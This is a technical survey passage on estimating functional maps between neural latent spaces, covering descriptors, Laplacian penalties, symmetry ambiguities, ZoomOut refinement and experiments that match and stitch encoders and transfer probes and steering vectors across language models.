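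The proof assumes that the model's attention patterns are a mixture of four simple types, which account for over 70% of the attention connections in real models. It also uses a simplified Transformer, and the experiments cover only random-walk data and one language model.

The graph here also generated the prompt, whereas a functional map uses a graph built from the representations, and this difference affects what "smooth" means. As the words took on the shape of the grid, their ordinary meanings faded from the representations because, according to Yang and colleagues, those meanings are rough functions on the grid.

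## Estimating the map from anchors, labels or geometry alone

When a researcher knows which items match, the functional map is the matrix product $C=\Phi_B^\top\Phi_A$. More often the matching is unknown, and the researcher estimates $C$ from functions that should correspond. These functions can come from a few anchors, class labels or the geometry of the two graphs.

### The least-squares problem

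A descriptor is a function that one can compute on both graphs and that the correct map should carry from one to the other, such as the distance to a particular anchor. Let the columns of $F_A$ hold $p$ descriptors on A's points, and let the columns of $F_B$ hold their counterparts on B's. Their spectral coefficients are $\hat F_A=\Phi_A^\top F_A$ and $\hat F_B=\Phi_B^\top F_B$, two matrices with $k$ rows and $p$ columns. Fumero and colleagues choose the $C$ that minimises

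$$\|C\hat F_A-\hat F_B\|_F^2+\alpha\,\|C\Lambda_A-\Lambda_BC\|_F^2+\beta\sum_{i}\|CS_i^A-S_i^BC\|_F^2.$$

The first term is the error in transferring the descriptors. The second is zero when the map commutes with the two Laplacians, as an isometry's map does. The third penalizes the map for not commuting with operators $S_i$ built from the descriptors. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the penalties.

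The penalties matter because descriptors are usually scarce. Each descriptor gives $k$ equations, but $C$ has $k^2$ entries. Five anchors and 50 eigenvectors give 250 equations for 2,500 unknowns, and infinitely many matrices satisfy them. Donati, Sharma and Ovsjanikov (2020), in *Deep Geometric Functional Maps*, note that minimizing the first term alone gives a unique $C$ only if there are at least $k$ linearly independent descriptors. Even then, small inconsistencies between the two models' descriptors can greatly change the fitted map.

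### A price on changing frequency

Each entry of $C\Lambda_A-\Lambda_BC$ is an entry of $C$ times a gap between two eigenvalues, so the Laplacian penalty has a simple form:

$$\|C\Lambda_A-\Lambda_BC\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(\lambda^A_j-\lambda^B_i)^2\,C_{ij}^2.$$

Ridge regression discourages large coefficients by adding the sum of their squares to the fitting error. The Laplacian penalty is a ridge penalty that weights each entry of the map separately. The weight is zero for an entry that maps one of A's patterns to a pattern of B with the same eigenvalue, and large for an entry that maps a broad pattern to a rapidly alternating pattern.

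Neither this penalty nor the descriptor term mixes the rows of $C$. With $\beta=0$, the problem therefore splits into $k$ separate ridge regressions, one for each row. Let $c_i$ be row $i$ of $C$ and $b_i$ row $i$ of $\hat F_B$, both written as columns. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$c_i=\Big(\hat F_A\hat F_A^\top+\alpha\,\mathrm{diag}_j\big((\lambda^A_j-\lambda^B_i)^2\big)\Big)^{-1}\hat F_A\,b_i.$$

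Donati and colleagues introduced this solution so that they could put the fit inside a neural network. Sarkar instead solves for all 2,500 entries in one large system. He adds a ridge term, $\lambda_2\|C\|_F^2$, but the rows remain independent, so fifty $50\times50$ systems would give the same answer with roughly 2,500 times less arithmetic. *DeepShapeMatchingKit* (Xie, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) solves all the rows in parallel on a graphics processor. With 200 eigenvectors, this was 33 times faster than solving them one by one and gave identical results.

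The penalty weights affect how much one can infer from the shape of $C$. Sarkar sets the Laplacian weight to 0.1 and the ordinary ridge weight to 0.001, so the two penalties on an entry are equal when the corresponding eigenvalues differ by 0.1. His eigenvalues are 0.013 apart on average, so the ridge penalty is stronger within about seven places of the diagonal, and it shrinks diagonal entries as readily as their neighbours.

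Ren, Panine and colleagues raise two objections to the Laplacian penalty in *Structured Regularization of Functional Map Computations* (2020). On a smooth surface the eigenvalues grow without limit, and the penalty can be infinite even for a trivial map. In their example, the eigenvalues of a surface and an enlarged copy of it differ by a constant factor, so the penalty is infinite for the obviously correct map between them. A graph has finitely many eigenvalues, so its penalty stays finite. The normalised Laplacian also avoids the problem of scale, since multiplying every edge weight by the same number leaves it unchanged.

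Their other objection does carry over to graphs. The penalty charges for a given eigenvalue gap equally at low and high frequencies, although high-frequency patterns are less stable. Ren and colleagues averaged the true maps for 100 non-isometric pairs of human bodies and found the same funnel as in the cat experiments, a shape that the penalty's prices lack. They replace each Laplacian $\Delta$ with its resolvent, $(\Delta^\gamma-\mu I)^{-1}$, where $\mu$ is a complex number and the exponent $\gamma$ controls the funnel. In the simplest case, with $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=\sqrt{-1}$, the price for a pair of eigenvalues $x$ and $y$ becomes

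$$\frac{(x-y)^2}{(1+x^2)(1+y^2)},$$

which falls as the eigenvalues grow. The change improved maps in a wide range of shape-matching tests, and it fits into the row-by-row solution because only the prices differ. Fumero and colleagues and Sarkar both use the plain penalty, so its value for latent spaces is unknown.

### Descriptors as multipliers

The third term in the objective gets more out of each descriptor. A point-to-point correspondence preserves products: multiplying two functions and then carrying the result across is the same as carrying both across and multiplying them there. In symbols, $T_F(fh)=T_F(f)\,T_F(h)$. Now treat a descriptor $f$ as a multiplier. The matrix

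$$S_f^A=\Phi_A^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(f)\,\Phi_A$$

takes a function's coefficients, multiplies the function by $f$ at every point, and returns the coefficients of the product. If $g$ is the counterpart of $f$ on B, the correct map satisfies $CS_f^A=S_g^BC$. The equation is exact in the full basis and approximate after truncation.

A descriptor used this way supplies $k^2$ equations, though many of them may be redundant. *Unsupervised Deep Learning for Structured Shape Matching* (2018) uses the same penalty to favour maps that come from matching points over more general, softer ones. The penalty makes $C$ harder to compute, because the product $S_g^BC$ mixes the rows of $C$ and the row-by-row solution no longer applies.

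### Anchors, labels and heat

Distances are the natural descriptors when anchors are available. Each anchor defines a pair of functions, one on A and one on B, that assign every point its distance from the anchor's version in that space. Fumero and colleagues use either the cosine distance or the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path through the neighbour graph. Sarkar instead places a small Gaussian bump at each anchor.

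Both choices are smoother than a spike at the anchor, so they lose less when truncation removes the rough part of each descriptor. A spike at one of 3,000 points keeps, on average, only 50/3,000 of its squared length in a basis of 50 eigenvectors. Distances also vary over the whole dataset, so each distance descriptor helps distinguish points far from the anchor.

Using class labels requires less information than using anchors. The descriptor for a class is 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere, so the researcher needs to know only which classes correspond across the two datasets, without matching individual items. Reshuffling items within a class leaves these descriptors unchanged, so labels can determine where a class maps, but the arrangement of its members has to come from the geometry. Ten classes also give at most ten independent descriptors, far fewer than the 50 that an unpenalised fit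 would need.

The heat kernel signature needs no correspondence at all. Put one unit of heat on point $i$ and let it spread through the graph for a time $\tau$. The amount still at $i$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{HKS}_\tau(i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\lambda_j\tau}\,\phi_j(i)^2.$$

Each value of $\tau$ gives one descriptor, which reflects the point's immediate neighbourhood when $\tau$ is small and a wider region when $\tau$ is large. Sarkar uses times evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The formula squares the eigenvectors' entries, so their arbitrary signs drop out and the descriptors can be compared across models without any known pairs.

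Fumero and colleagues compared all three kinds of descriptor on two convolutional autoencoders trained on handwritten digits from different random starts. They scored each descriptor's map by how highly it ranked each test image's true counterpart. Geodesic and cosine distances to ten anchors did best, ahead of class labels, the heat kernel signature and the related wave kernel signature. Geodesic distance gave the same result as cosine distance, and has the advantage that it can be used without knowing which distance produced the graph. Maps with clearer diagonals also had better rankings, as in the team's noise test.

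The test used one easy dataset and one architecture, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. On a much harder pair, an image encoder and a text encoder, Sarkar's heat kernel signatures matched 0.7% of 1,000 photographs to the right caption, compared with 0.1% by chance.

A network can also learn the descriptors. Solving a linear system is differentiable, so the network can be trained to improve the resulting map. Donati and colleagues did this for 3D shapes. *Graph Alignment via Dual-Pass Spectral Encoding and Latent Space Communication* does it for graphs, using a graph neural network to compute the descriptors and a training objective that favours invertible, nearly isometric maps.

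### The four-node path, solved

Suppose that two models both produce the path a–b–c–d, and that the eigenvector software happened to return B's first non-constant eigenvector with the opposite sign. With the two smooth patterns kept, each point has these spectral coordinates:

| Point | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.653, 0.5) | (−0.653, 0.5) |
| b | (0.271, −0.5) | (−0.271, −0.5) |
| c | (−0.271, −0.5) | (0.271, −0.5) |
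| d | (−0.653, 0.5) | (0.653, 0.5) |

The correct map flips the first coordinate, so it is $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$. Can a single anchor at a recover it?

Take a spike at a as the descriptor. Its coefficients are the coordinates of a, which are $(0.653,0.5)$ in A and $(-0.653,0.5)$ in B. For the first row of $C$ this gives one equation in two unknowns,

$$0.653\,C_{11}+0.5\,C_{12}=-0.653.$$

The Laplacian penalty supplies what is missing. The two eigenvalues are 0.586 and 2, and the squared gap between them is 2. The diagonal entries are therefore free and the off-diagonal ones cost $2\alpha$ times their square. The closed-form solution for the first row becomes

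$$\begin{pmatrix}0.427&0.327\\0.327&0.25+2\alpha\end{pmatrix}c_1=\begin{pmatrix}-0.427\\-0.327\end{pmatrix},$$

and $c_1=(-1,0)$ solves it for every positive $\alpha$. The second row comes out as $(0,1)$ in the same way. One anchor has fixed the whole map, because the penalty ruled out any mixing between the two patterns and left only their signs and sizes to find.

Without the penalty, the $2\times2$ matrix has no inverse. The usual convention is then to take the solution with the smallest entries, which is

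$$C=\begin{pmatrix}-0.63&-0.48\\0.48&0.37\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps the anchor exactly to its target, so its descriptor error is zero, but it also maps all four points onto one line. Adding the descriptor-operator term for this one anchor wouldn't help, because the matrix already satisfies it.

Labels can leave a different ambiguity in the map. If a and b belong to one class and c and d to the other, the class indicators have a component along the first pattern but none along the second. The fit recovers the correct sign, $C_{11}=-1$, but neither the labels nor the Laplacian penalty determines $C_{22}$.

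### What symmetry leaves open

The heat kernel signature does worse on the path. The squared coordinates of a and d are equal, so the two ends have the same signature at every time $\tau$, and so do b and c. This symmetry means the descriptors have no component along the first pattern. The fit finds $C_{22}=1$, and the penalty sets the off-diagonal entries to zero, but $C_{11}$ can take any value without changing the objective. Every point goes to its counterpart if $C_{11}=-1$, but the path is reversed if $C_{11}=1$, so a goes to d.

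A symmetry of a graph is a rearrangement of its points that preserves every edge weight, so anything computed from the edge weights alone is the same before and after it. Every geometric descriptor and both penalties therefore give the correct matching and its mirror image equal scores, and adding more signatures, using longer times or increasing $\alpha$ cannot distinguish them.

The least-squares fit may also return neither map. The objective is convex, so the average of two equally good maps is at least as good as either. On the path, the average of $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, which an ordinary ridge term would also select. This map sends both ends of the path to the same place and does not correspond to any matching.

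When Ovsjanikov and colleagues matched two horses using descriptors alone, the resulting map did not distinguish left from right. Adding known point pairs produced the map that swaps the two sides. Subtracting that map from the first one recovered the map that matches left to left.

The general remedy is information from outside the geometry, but it has to break the particular symmetry. Reversing a three-point chain leaves the middle point in place, so an anchor there doesn't help. Labels that put both ends of a four-node path in one class and both middle points in the other don't help either. For surfaces, *Deep Orientation-Aware Functional Maps* (2022) instead adds a second map, between tangent vector fields on the two surfaces, that is valid only if the matching preserves orientation. The method uses complex numbers to describe directions on a two-dimensional surface, so it has no direct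 counterpart for a neighbour graph.

Latent spaces are unlikely to have exact symmetries, but near-symmetries cause the same problem when noise exceeds the difference between the two candidates. Two classes of similar size and spread, with similar surroundings, would have nearly the same heat kernel signatures, so a fit without anchors or labels could easily swap them.

### Reading matched points off the map

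A functional map transfers functions, and many uses need matched items. To find the counterpart of a point $x$ in A, start with a spike at $x$. Its coefficients are the point's own spectral coordinates, $\phi_A(x)$, which form row $x$ of $\Phi_A$. The map sends them to $C\phi_A(x)$. A spike at a point $y$ of B has coefficients $\phi_B(y)$, so the best match is the $y$ for which

$$\|C\,\phi_A(x)-\phi_B(y)\|$$

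is smallest. This is a nearest-neighbour search in $k$ dimensions. One could instead pick the point where the transferred function is highest, as Ovsjanikov and colleagues did in one of their experiments, but that rule favours points whose own coordinates are large.

The search can also run in the other direction, matching each $y$ to the nearest $C\phi_A(x)$, and the two directions can give different matchings. Under the unpenalised map from the path example, searching from A matches a to its counterpart but matches b, c and d all to c in B. Searching from B matches all four points correctly, though for d the correct match is at distance 0.794 and the second nearest point is at 0.804. Under the correct map, both directions match all four points correctly.

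Searching from B's side also gives every point $y$ exactly one partner $T(y)$ in A, so a function $f$ on A has an unambiguous counterpart on B, $g(y)=f(T(y))$, even if some points of A have several partners and others have none. The 2017 course notes by Ovsjanikov and colleagues likewise point out that a matching that isn't one-to-one maps functions in the opposite direction to points.

Fumero and colleagues use the search to turn a handful of anchors into thousands. They match all the nodes of the two graphs, treat the matches as additional anchors, and fit an ordinary transformation such as Procrustes alignment to the enlarged set.

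### Refining the map with ZoomOut

Small maps are easier to estimate than large ones, but they give only rough matches. *ZoomOut* (Melzi, Ren and colleagues, 2019) starts with a small map and enlarges it without new descriptors. Given a $k\times k$ map $C_k$ from A's functions to B's, it repeats the following steps.

1. For every point $y$ of B, find the point $x$ of A that minimises $\|C_k\phi_A(x)-\phi_B(y)\|$, using the first $k$ eigenvectors of each graph.
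2. Record the matches in a matrix $\Pi$ with one row for each point of B and one column for each point of A. Each row has a 1 in the column of the matched point and zeros elsewhere.
3. Compute a larger map from the first $k+1$ eigenvectors: $C_{k+1}=(\Phi_B^{(k+1)})^\top\,\Pi\,\Phi_A^{(k+1)}$.
4. Go back to the first step with $k+1$ in place of $k$, and stop at the desired size.

The matching step uses $k$ eigenvectors and the rebuilding step uses $k+1$. Fumero and colleagues refine their maps with this algorithm, but the appendix to their paper uses the index $k$ in the rebuilding formula and defines the indexed symbol as a single column. Taken literally, the formula yields one number instead of a larger matrix. It also reverses the direction of $C$ relative to their objective. The original description of the algorithm is a safer guide for writing the loop from scratch.

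On the path, the map $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1)$ matches all four points correctly. Rebuilding the map from these matches with the third non-constant eigenvector included gives $\mathrm{diag}(-1,1,s)$, where $s$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the sign that the software chose for that eigenvector in each model. The matches determine the new entries, even though the descriptors contained no information about the third eigenvector.

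Melzi and colleagues also explain why the map should grow gradually. They show that the loop approximately minimises

$$\sum_k\frac1k\,\|C_k^\top C_k-I\|_F^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the top left $k\times k$ block of the map. This asks every such block to be orthogonal, which is a much stronger demand than asking it of the full matrix. The $1\times1$ block must be $1$ or $-1$. In an orthogonal $2\times2$ block that leaves no room for anything else in the first row or column, so the second diagonal entry must also be $1$ or $-1$. Continuing in this way makes the whole matrix diagonal. When the two Laplacians have the same eigenvalues and none repeats, the sum is zero only for an isometry.

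On 300 pairs of human bodies, the loop cut the average matching error by about three quarters. It was more accurate than the best competing method and about 19 times faster. The starting maps in these experiments had $20\times20$ entries, and in other experiments as few as 4 eigenvectors were enough to start from.

The starting map must already resolve any symmetries, however. For animal shapes, 4 eigenvectors were enough to distinguish left from right, but distinguishing a human's front from its back took about 15. Starting maps that confused left with right, front with back and arms with legs sometimes led to poor final maps. The method also fails on shapes that are far from isometric. This is the more worrying limit for latent spaces, because the loop pushes the map towards an isometry whether or not one exists.

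After each enlargement, Sarkar replaces $C$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix. The original method, by Melzi and colleagues, deliberately avoids forcing the map to be orthogonal, although an older refinement method did so. The replacement makes every map perfectly orthogonal, however bad the matching, so any test of the fit's orthogonality has to use the map from before that step.

### Signs of a bad fit

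A low objective value is weak evidence of a good map, since the unpenalised fit on the path had zero descriptor error. Inspecting the matrix itself is more informative.

Very large entries are the clearest warning that an estimated map is wrong. If the two graphs hold the same items and the matching is one-to-one, every entry of the true map is an inner product of two unit vectors, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the map never lengthens a function. For the fitted map between the image and text encoders, Sarkar measures the departure from orthogonality as $\|C^\top C-I\|_F/k$ and reports 70.15 for $k=50$. For a true map of that size, the measure cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. A value of 70.15 means that the fitted map stretches at least one function more than twentyfold.

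The figure must come from the estimation, because no matching of the 1,000 photographs to their captions could produce it. Sarkar treats it as a property of the two encoders. Part of the reason may be that he used 50 anchors for this fit, which gives each row 50 equations for 50 unknowns. A least-squares fit with weak penalties is often most unstable when the two numbers are equal. Refitting with more anchors or a heavier ridge term would show whether the large entries persist. Since he knows all the pairs, he could also compute the true map directly for comparison.

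Another warning sign is a map with most of its weight in a few rows. Each row of $C$ belongs to one of B's patterns, so when a few rows dominate, many different functions on A map to nearly the same function on B. Sarkar's map had most of its weight in bands around rows 15 and 30. The unpenalised map on the path is an extreme case because its two rows are multiples of each other, so everything it transfers lies along one line.

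A collapsed map tends to match many points to one. Melzi and colleagues count the points that receive no match. They also map each point to the other shape and back, and measure how far it lands from where it started. On ten pairs of human bodies, the starting maps left 72% of the points without a match, and the refined maps left 24%. The round-trip test is just as easy to run on neighbour graphs. On the path with the unpenalised map, b goes to c in B and returns to c in A instead of b, so the error can be detected without knowing the true matching.

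Full coverage doesn't guarantee a good map. A competing method that requires a one-to-one matching covered every point, but its average error was slightly higher than ZoomOut's, and it distorted the distances between neighbouring points about thirty times as much. Symmetric errors also pass the round-trip test, because two reversals return every point to where it started.

Repeating the fit from slightly different starting points can reveal mistakes in the map. Melzi and colleagues added random noise to one $4\times4$ starting map 100 times and refined each version. In 94 runs the result was nearly the same, and in the other six it mixed the correct matching with its mirror image. A more direct check is to hold back a few anchors from the fit and see whether the map sends them to the right places. This can expose mistakes even when the matrix looks tidy.

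## Matching items and joining models that share a data type

A functional map can help find an item's counterpart in another model, or feed one model's representations into part of another. Fumero and colleagues tested both uses on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Their map helped a great deal when there were few anchors, but hardly at all when there were hundreds.

### Two ways to use the map

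Spectral matching compares items by their mapped coefficients. If $f_x$ lists the distances from an item $x$ to every node of A's graph, the mapped coefficients of $x$ are $C\,\Phi_A^\top f_x$. The predicted counterpart is the item $y$ of B whose coefficients, $\Phi_B^\top f_y$, are most similar. The list $f_x$ is like a relative representation with every node as an anchor, but it doesn't require knowing which of A's nodes correspond to which of B's.

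Anchor expansion uses the map only once, to match the nodes of the two graphs. It then fits an ordinary rotation $R$ to the original vectors of the matched nodes and applies $R$ to every new item.

Anchor expansion should be more accurate for two reasons. First, the rotation acts on the whole vector, whereas fifty coefficients put an item in the right region but blur the differences between close neighbours. Second, fitting the rotation to many pairs averages out matching mistakes. In 300 dimensions the rotation has 44,850 free parameters, and 2,000 matched pairs supply 600,000 equations. If most wrong matches land near the right item, in no consistent direction, their errors largely cancel. However, anchor expansion requires the two latent spaces to differ by little more than a rotation. The functional map has a weaker requirement, that distances along the data surface agree.

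### Finding the same word in two embeddings

For the word test, Fumero and colleagues took 20,000 words that FastText and Word2Vec share. They built both graphs from the same 2,000 words and tested retrieval on the other 18,000, again scoring it by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Ranking the 18,000 candidates at random would score about 0.0006. A query whose correct word isn't ranked first contributes at most ½, so a score of 0.85 means that the correct word came first for between 70% and 85% of the queries.

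| Method | 2 anchors | 5 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rotation alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Linear map alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| LFM, spectral matching | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LFM, then rotation | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LFM, then linear map | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

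With five anchors, anchor expansion is nearly perfect and the rotation alone is useless. The standard versions of both embeddings have 300 dimensions, and five pairs of vectors determine the rotation on at most five of them, leaving it arbitrary on the rest. With 300 anchors, the rotation alone performs almost as well as anchor expansion.

The LFM scores do not change between 5 and 300 anchors, probably because the ZoomOut refinement tends to reach the same final map from any good enough starting map, which two anchors evidently don't provide.

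The linear map collapses at 300 anchors because each output coordinate then has 300 equations and 300 unknown weights. The fit therefore reproduces every anchor exactly, including the part of the data that follows no linear rule. The solution is $M=X^{-1}Y$, where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the anchor vectors. A square matrix of fairly arbitrary vectors usually has a singular value $s$ close to zero, and inverting the matrix multiplies the noise in that direction by $1/s$. With 150 anchors, the singular values stay further from zero. With the 2,000 pairs from anchor expansion, the noise averages out and the linear map scores 0.99. A rotation never has this problem because all its singular values are 1.

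This explanation is incomplete, because an affine map has one more unknown per coordinate and still scored 0.95 at 300 anchors. The fitting procedure probably matters too. For instance, an iterative fit that stops early would never reach the huge weights.

### A harder test with bird photographs

Fumero and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of 200 bird species, using general-purpose image encoders. With 5, 50 and 250 anchors, anchor expansion scored 0.05, 0.24 and 0.34. The rotation alone scored 0.00, 0.06 and 0.33.

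The map quadrupled the score at 50 anchors but made little difference at 250. Five anchors, which had been enough for the words, were nearly useless here. Photographs of one species are hard to tell apart, and these encoders may differ more from each other than the two word embeddings do. It's unclear how much better any rotation could do. The encoders' vectors have several hundred dimensions, so even 250 correct pairs leave much of the rotation undetermined.

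The advantage can also disappear altogether. On image–text retrieval, Sarkar found that the functional map trailed Procrustes alignment at every number of anchors.

### Stitching image encoders to classifiers

The stitching test used four pre-trained image encoders: three vision transformers of different sizes and DINOv2. Fumero and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on one encoder's vectors. They then gave it another encoder's vectors after a rotation, with no further training of either part. They did this for every pair of encoders on several datasets, including ImageNet, handwritten digits, the bird photographs, and CIFAR-100 with both its coarse and its fine labels. (The list also includes AgNews, a collection of news articles, though all four of the named encoders take images.)

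Anchor expansion gave higher accuracy than the rotation alone on every dataset when there were few anchors. The rotation alone caught up once it had more than about 50 anchors. Fumero and colleagues attribute the LFM plateau to the 50 eigenvectors, which limit how precisely the map can match nodes. Adding correct anchors keeps improving the rotation fitted directly to them, while the expanded set always contains some wrong matches.

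A second version of the test used only class labels as descriptors, with no anchors. Results were good on both the coarse and the fine labels of CIFAR-100, although the fine ones were harder. DINOv2, which learned without labels, was also harder to pair with an encoder trained to classify.

The label-only result has limited practical use, because someone who has labelled examples for the second encoder could train a new classifier on them directly. The existing classifier needs only to receive each class in roughly the right place, and the labels specify which class goes where. The test is better evidence that the two encoders arrange their classes similarly than that stitching saves work.

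The team also stitched the encoder of one small autoencoder to the decoder of another, using 10 anchors for digits and clothing and 50 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The reconstructions looked better with the functional map than with the rotation alone, but the team reported no scores for this comparison.

### When anchors are scarce

These experiments leave out the cases where a functional map would be most useful. Both models encode items from the same collection, and in the word test the two graphs contain exactly the same words, so a perfect matching of the nodes exists. Fumero and colleagues note that their method assumes a full correspondence and isn't designed for data that overlap only partly. The encoders are also small by current standards, the largest having about 300 million parameters.

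Anyone who can run both models can create anchors by giving them the same inputs. With several hundred anchors, a plain rotation did about as well as the functional map in all three tests. Anchors are scarce when someone has stored embeddings but not the model that produced them, or when privacy rules keep two datasets apart. In those cases, the two samples often contain different items.

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) shows why this matters. Suppose two models agree on the distances between data points. If both encoded the same items in an unknown order, the table of pairwise distances almost surely identifies every item, because no two distances in a random sample are equal. If they encoded separate samples, distances can identify the alignment only when the data distribution has no symmetry, and near-symmetries can also make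 alignment fail. On photographs of faces, 7 of 35 alignments failed, all by matching faces to their mirror images.

### Aligning spheres without a spectral basis

Several newer methods use the geometry of the latent spaces without computing any eigenvectors. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale every vector to unit length, so that both datasets lie on a sphere, and turn one sphere until the two clouds of points fit together. If $\theta_{ij}(R)$ is the angle between A's point $i$, after the rotation $R$, and B's point $j$, their method maximises

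$$J_\sigma(R)=\frac1{mn}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}(R)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of points. The width $\sigma$ starts at around 4, where only the overall shape of each cloud matters, and shrinks to about 0.1, where individual points do. No anchors are necessary, though the method can use them as a starting point or give them extra weight in the sum.

The team trained pairs of identical image classifiers and stitched them together, using 1,024 images to find the rotation. The table gives the accuracy of the stitched models.

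| Dataset | Rotation from 1,024 anchors | Sphere matching, no anchors | LFM, no anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.8% | 96.6% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% | 1.4% |

Random guessing scores 1% on CIFAR-100. The comparison puts the functional map at a disadvantage, because without anchors or labels it has to rely on descriptors such as the heat kernel signature. But the comparison shows that the anchor-free form isn't ready for use, even between two models with the same architecture.

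In a test on English and French word vectors, both methods used 100 anchor words and translated them correctly. For four other words (forest, horse, flower and bird), sphere matching ranked the correct translation first, second, third and seventh. LFM ranked the French word for forest fourth and had none of the other three in its top ten. Four words are only an illustration, but these results contrast sharply with the score of 0.99 for FastText and Word2Vec. In this test, the two sides differ in both language and vocabulary.

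Sphere matching is slow and unreliable. Many runs get stuck on a wrong alignment, so the team kept the best of 50 random starts, and finding a decent rotation takes about an hour. Small changes to the settings can have large, unexplained effects. At a narrow width, high values of $J_\sigma$ went with high stitching accuracy, so $J_\sigma$ can be used to identify a good run without knowing any pairs. More complex latent spaces, such as those of word vectors, often still need anchors.

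Alignment can also reveal what one model represents and another doesn't. Narayanaswamy and colleagues aligned DINOv2, trained only on images, with the image encoder of CLIP, trained on images with captions. They looked for pictures whose CLIP vectors had few counterparts nearby. Pennants, banners, tags and jerseys, which tend to have writing on them, ranked near the top. Procrustes alignment, LFM and sphere matching gave largely the same list.

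### Measuring distance through the decoder

All the methods so far measure distances or angles between latent vectors, and stretching a latent space changes these even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, avoid the problem by measuring how much the output changes. They draw a straight line from an item's vector $z$ to an anchor's vector $a$, pass evenly spaced points on the line through the decoder $D$, and add up the steps:

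$$d(z,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|D(\gamma_j)-D(\gamma_{j-1})\big\|,\qquad \gamma_j=z+\tfrac{j}{N}(a-z).$$

If a second model stretches the latent space and its decoder undoes the stretch, the outputs along the line stay the same, and so does $d$. These distances to the anchors replace the cosines in a relative representation. $d$ uses a straight line because the true distance follows the shortest route, which is slow to compute. With eight steps, the two distances ranked pairs of images almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

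The method found almost every counterpart between small autoencoders using few anchors. Image encoders have no decoder, so the team trained a small network on top of each one as a substitute. The results depend heavily on whether this network learns to predict class labels or to tell each training image from all the others.

| | Cosine | Class network | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (MRR), CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
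| Retrieval (MRR), birds | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Stitching accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Stitching accuracy, ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The class network ignores most differences within a class, which helps a stitched classifier but, with only ten classes, makes individual photographs very hard to find. These results took 500 anchors, or 1,000 for ImageNet, so they don't show how well the method works with fewer, where a functional map has its advantage. Straight lines can also cross regions with no data, where the measure is less accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest using a neighbour graph to keep the path close to the data. One could also build a functional map's neighbour graphs from distances measured through the decoder.

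Syrota and colleagues use decoder-based distances without anchors. They look for the matching between two separate samples that best preserves these distances, then fit a flexible neural network, rather than a rotation, to that matching. They tested the method on variational autoencoders, which are trained to keep their latent vectors close to a chosen distribution.

The results show that a better functional map can't help anchor expansion if the last step is a rotation and the spaces don't differ by a rotation. When two models had different chosen distributions, even a rotation fitted to the true pairs ranked the right counterpart first for only 51% of digit test images and 7% of clothing images. The new method reached 96% and 87% without any pairs. It beat every competing method in all nine image settings, and LFM was never the strongest of the other methods that use neither pairs nor labels.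 The new method requires latent spaces of equal width, and the experiments used eight decoders per model to get reliable distances.

### Carrying probes and steering vectors between language models

No one appears to have published a functional map that carries probes or steering vectors from one language model to another. Existing work mostly uses linear maps, partly because anchors are plentiful. Any text run through both models provides one.

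Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, using 12,800 neutral texts. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but they need different treatment. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, so it moves forward through the map from A to B, as $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ turns a hidden state into a score. If the reverse map gives $h_A\approx M_{B\to A}h_B+b$, then

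$$w^\top h_A\approx (M_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b,$$

so the probe for B is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. For a rotation the two rules agree. For other maps they don't, and each kind of vector transferred well only under its own rule.

Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than the neutral ones, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

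When an affine map is applied to a steering vector, its constant shift should be left out, because subtracting one mapped state from another cancels the shift. Chen and colleagues omit it for this reason. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers steering vectors from small models to large ones, but its formula adds the shift.

Other work fits the map to the two models' unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, instead of to activations on shared texts. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), steering vectors mapped this way from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked on the 8-billion-parameter version, in most cases with effects similar to those of its own vectors. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same technique to move a probe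 vector from a model specialised for one task to a general reasoning model.

The method closest to a functional map in this area is probably that of Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. It measures the distance between two prompts by how much a model's next-token predictions for them differ. These distances do not depend on the coordinates of the activations, so they can be used to transfer a probe from one model to another. A probe for eight semantic categories was 72% accurate on the model it was trained on and 66% accurate on other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

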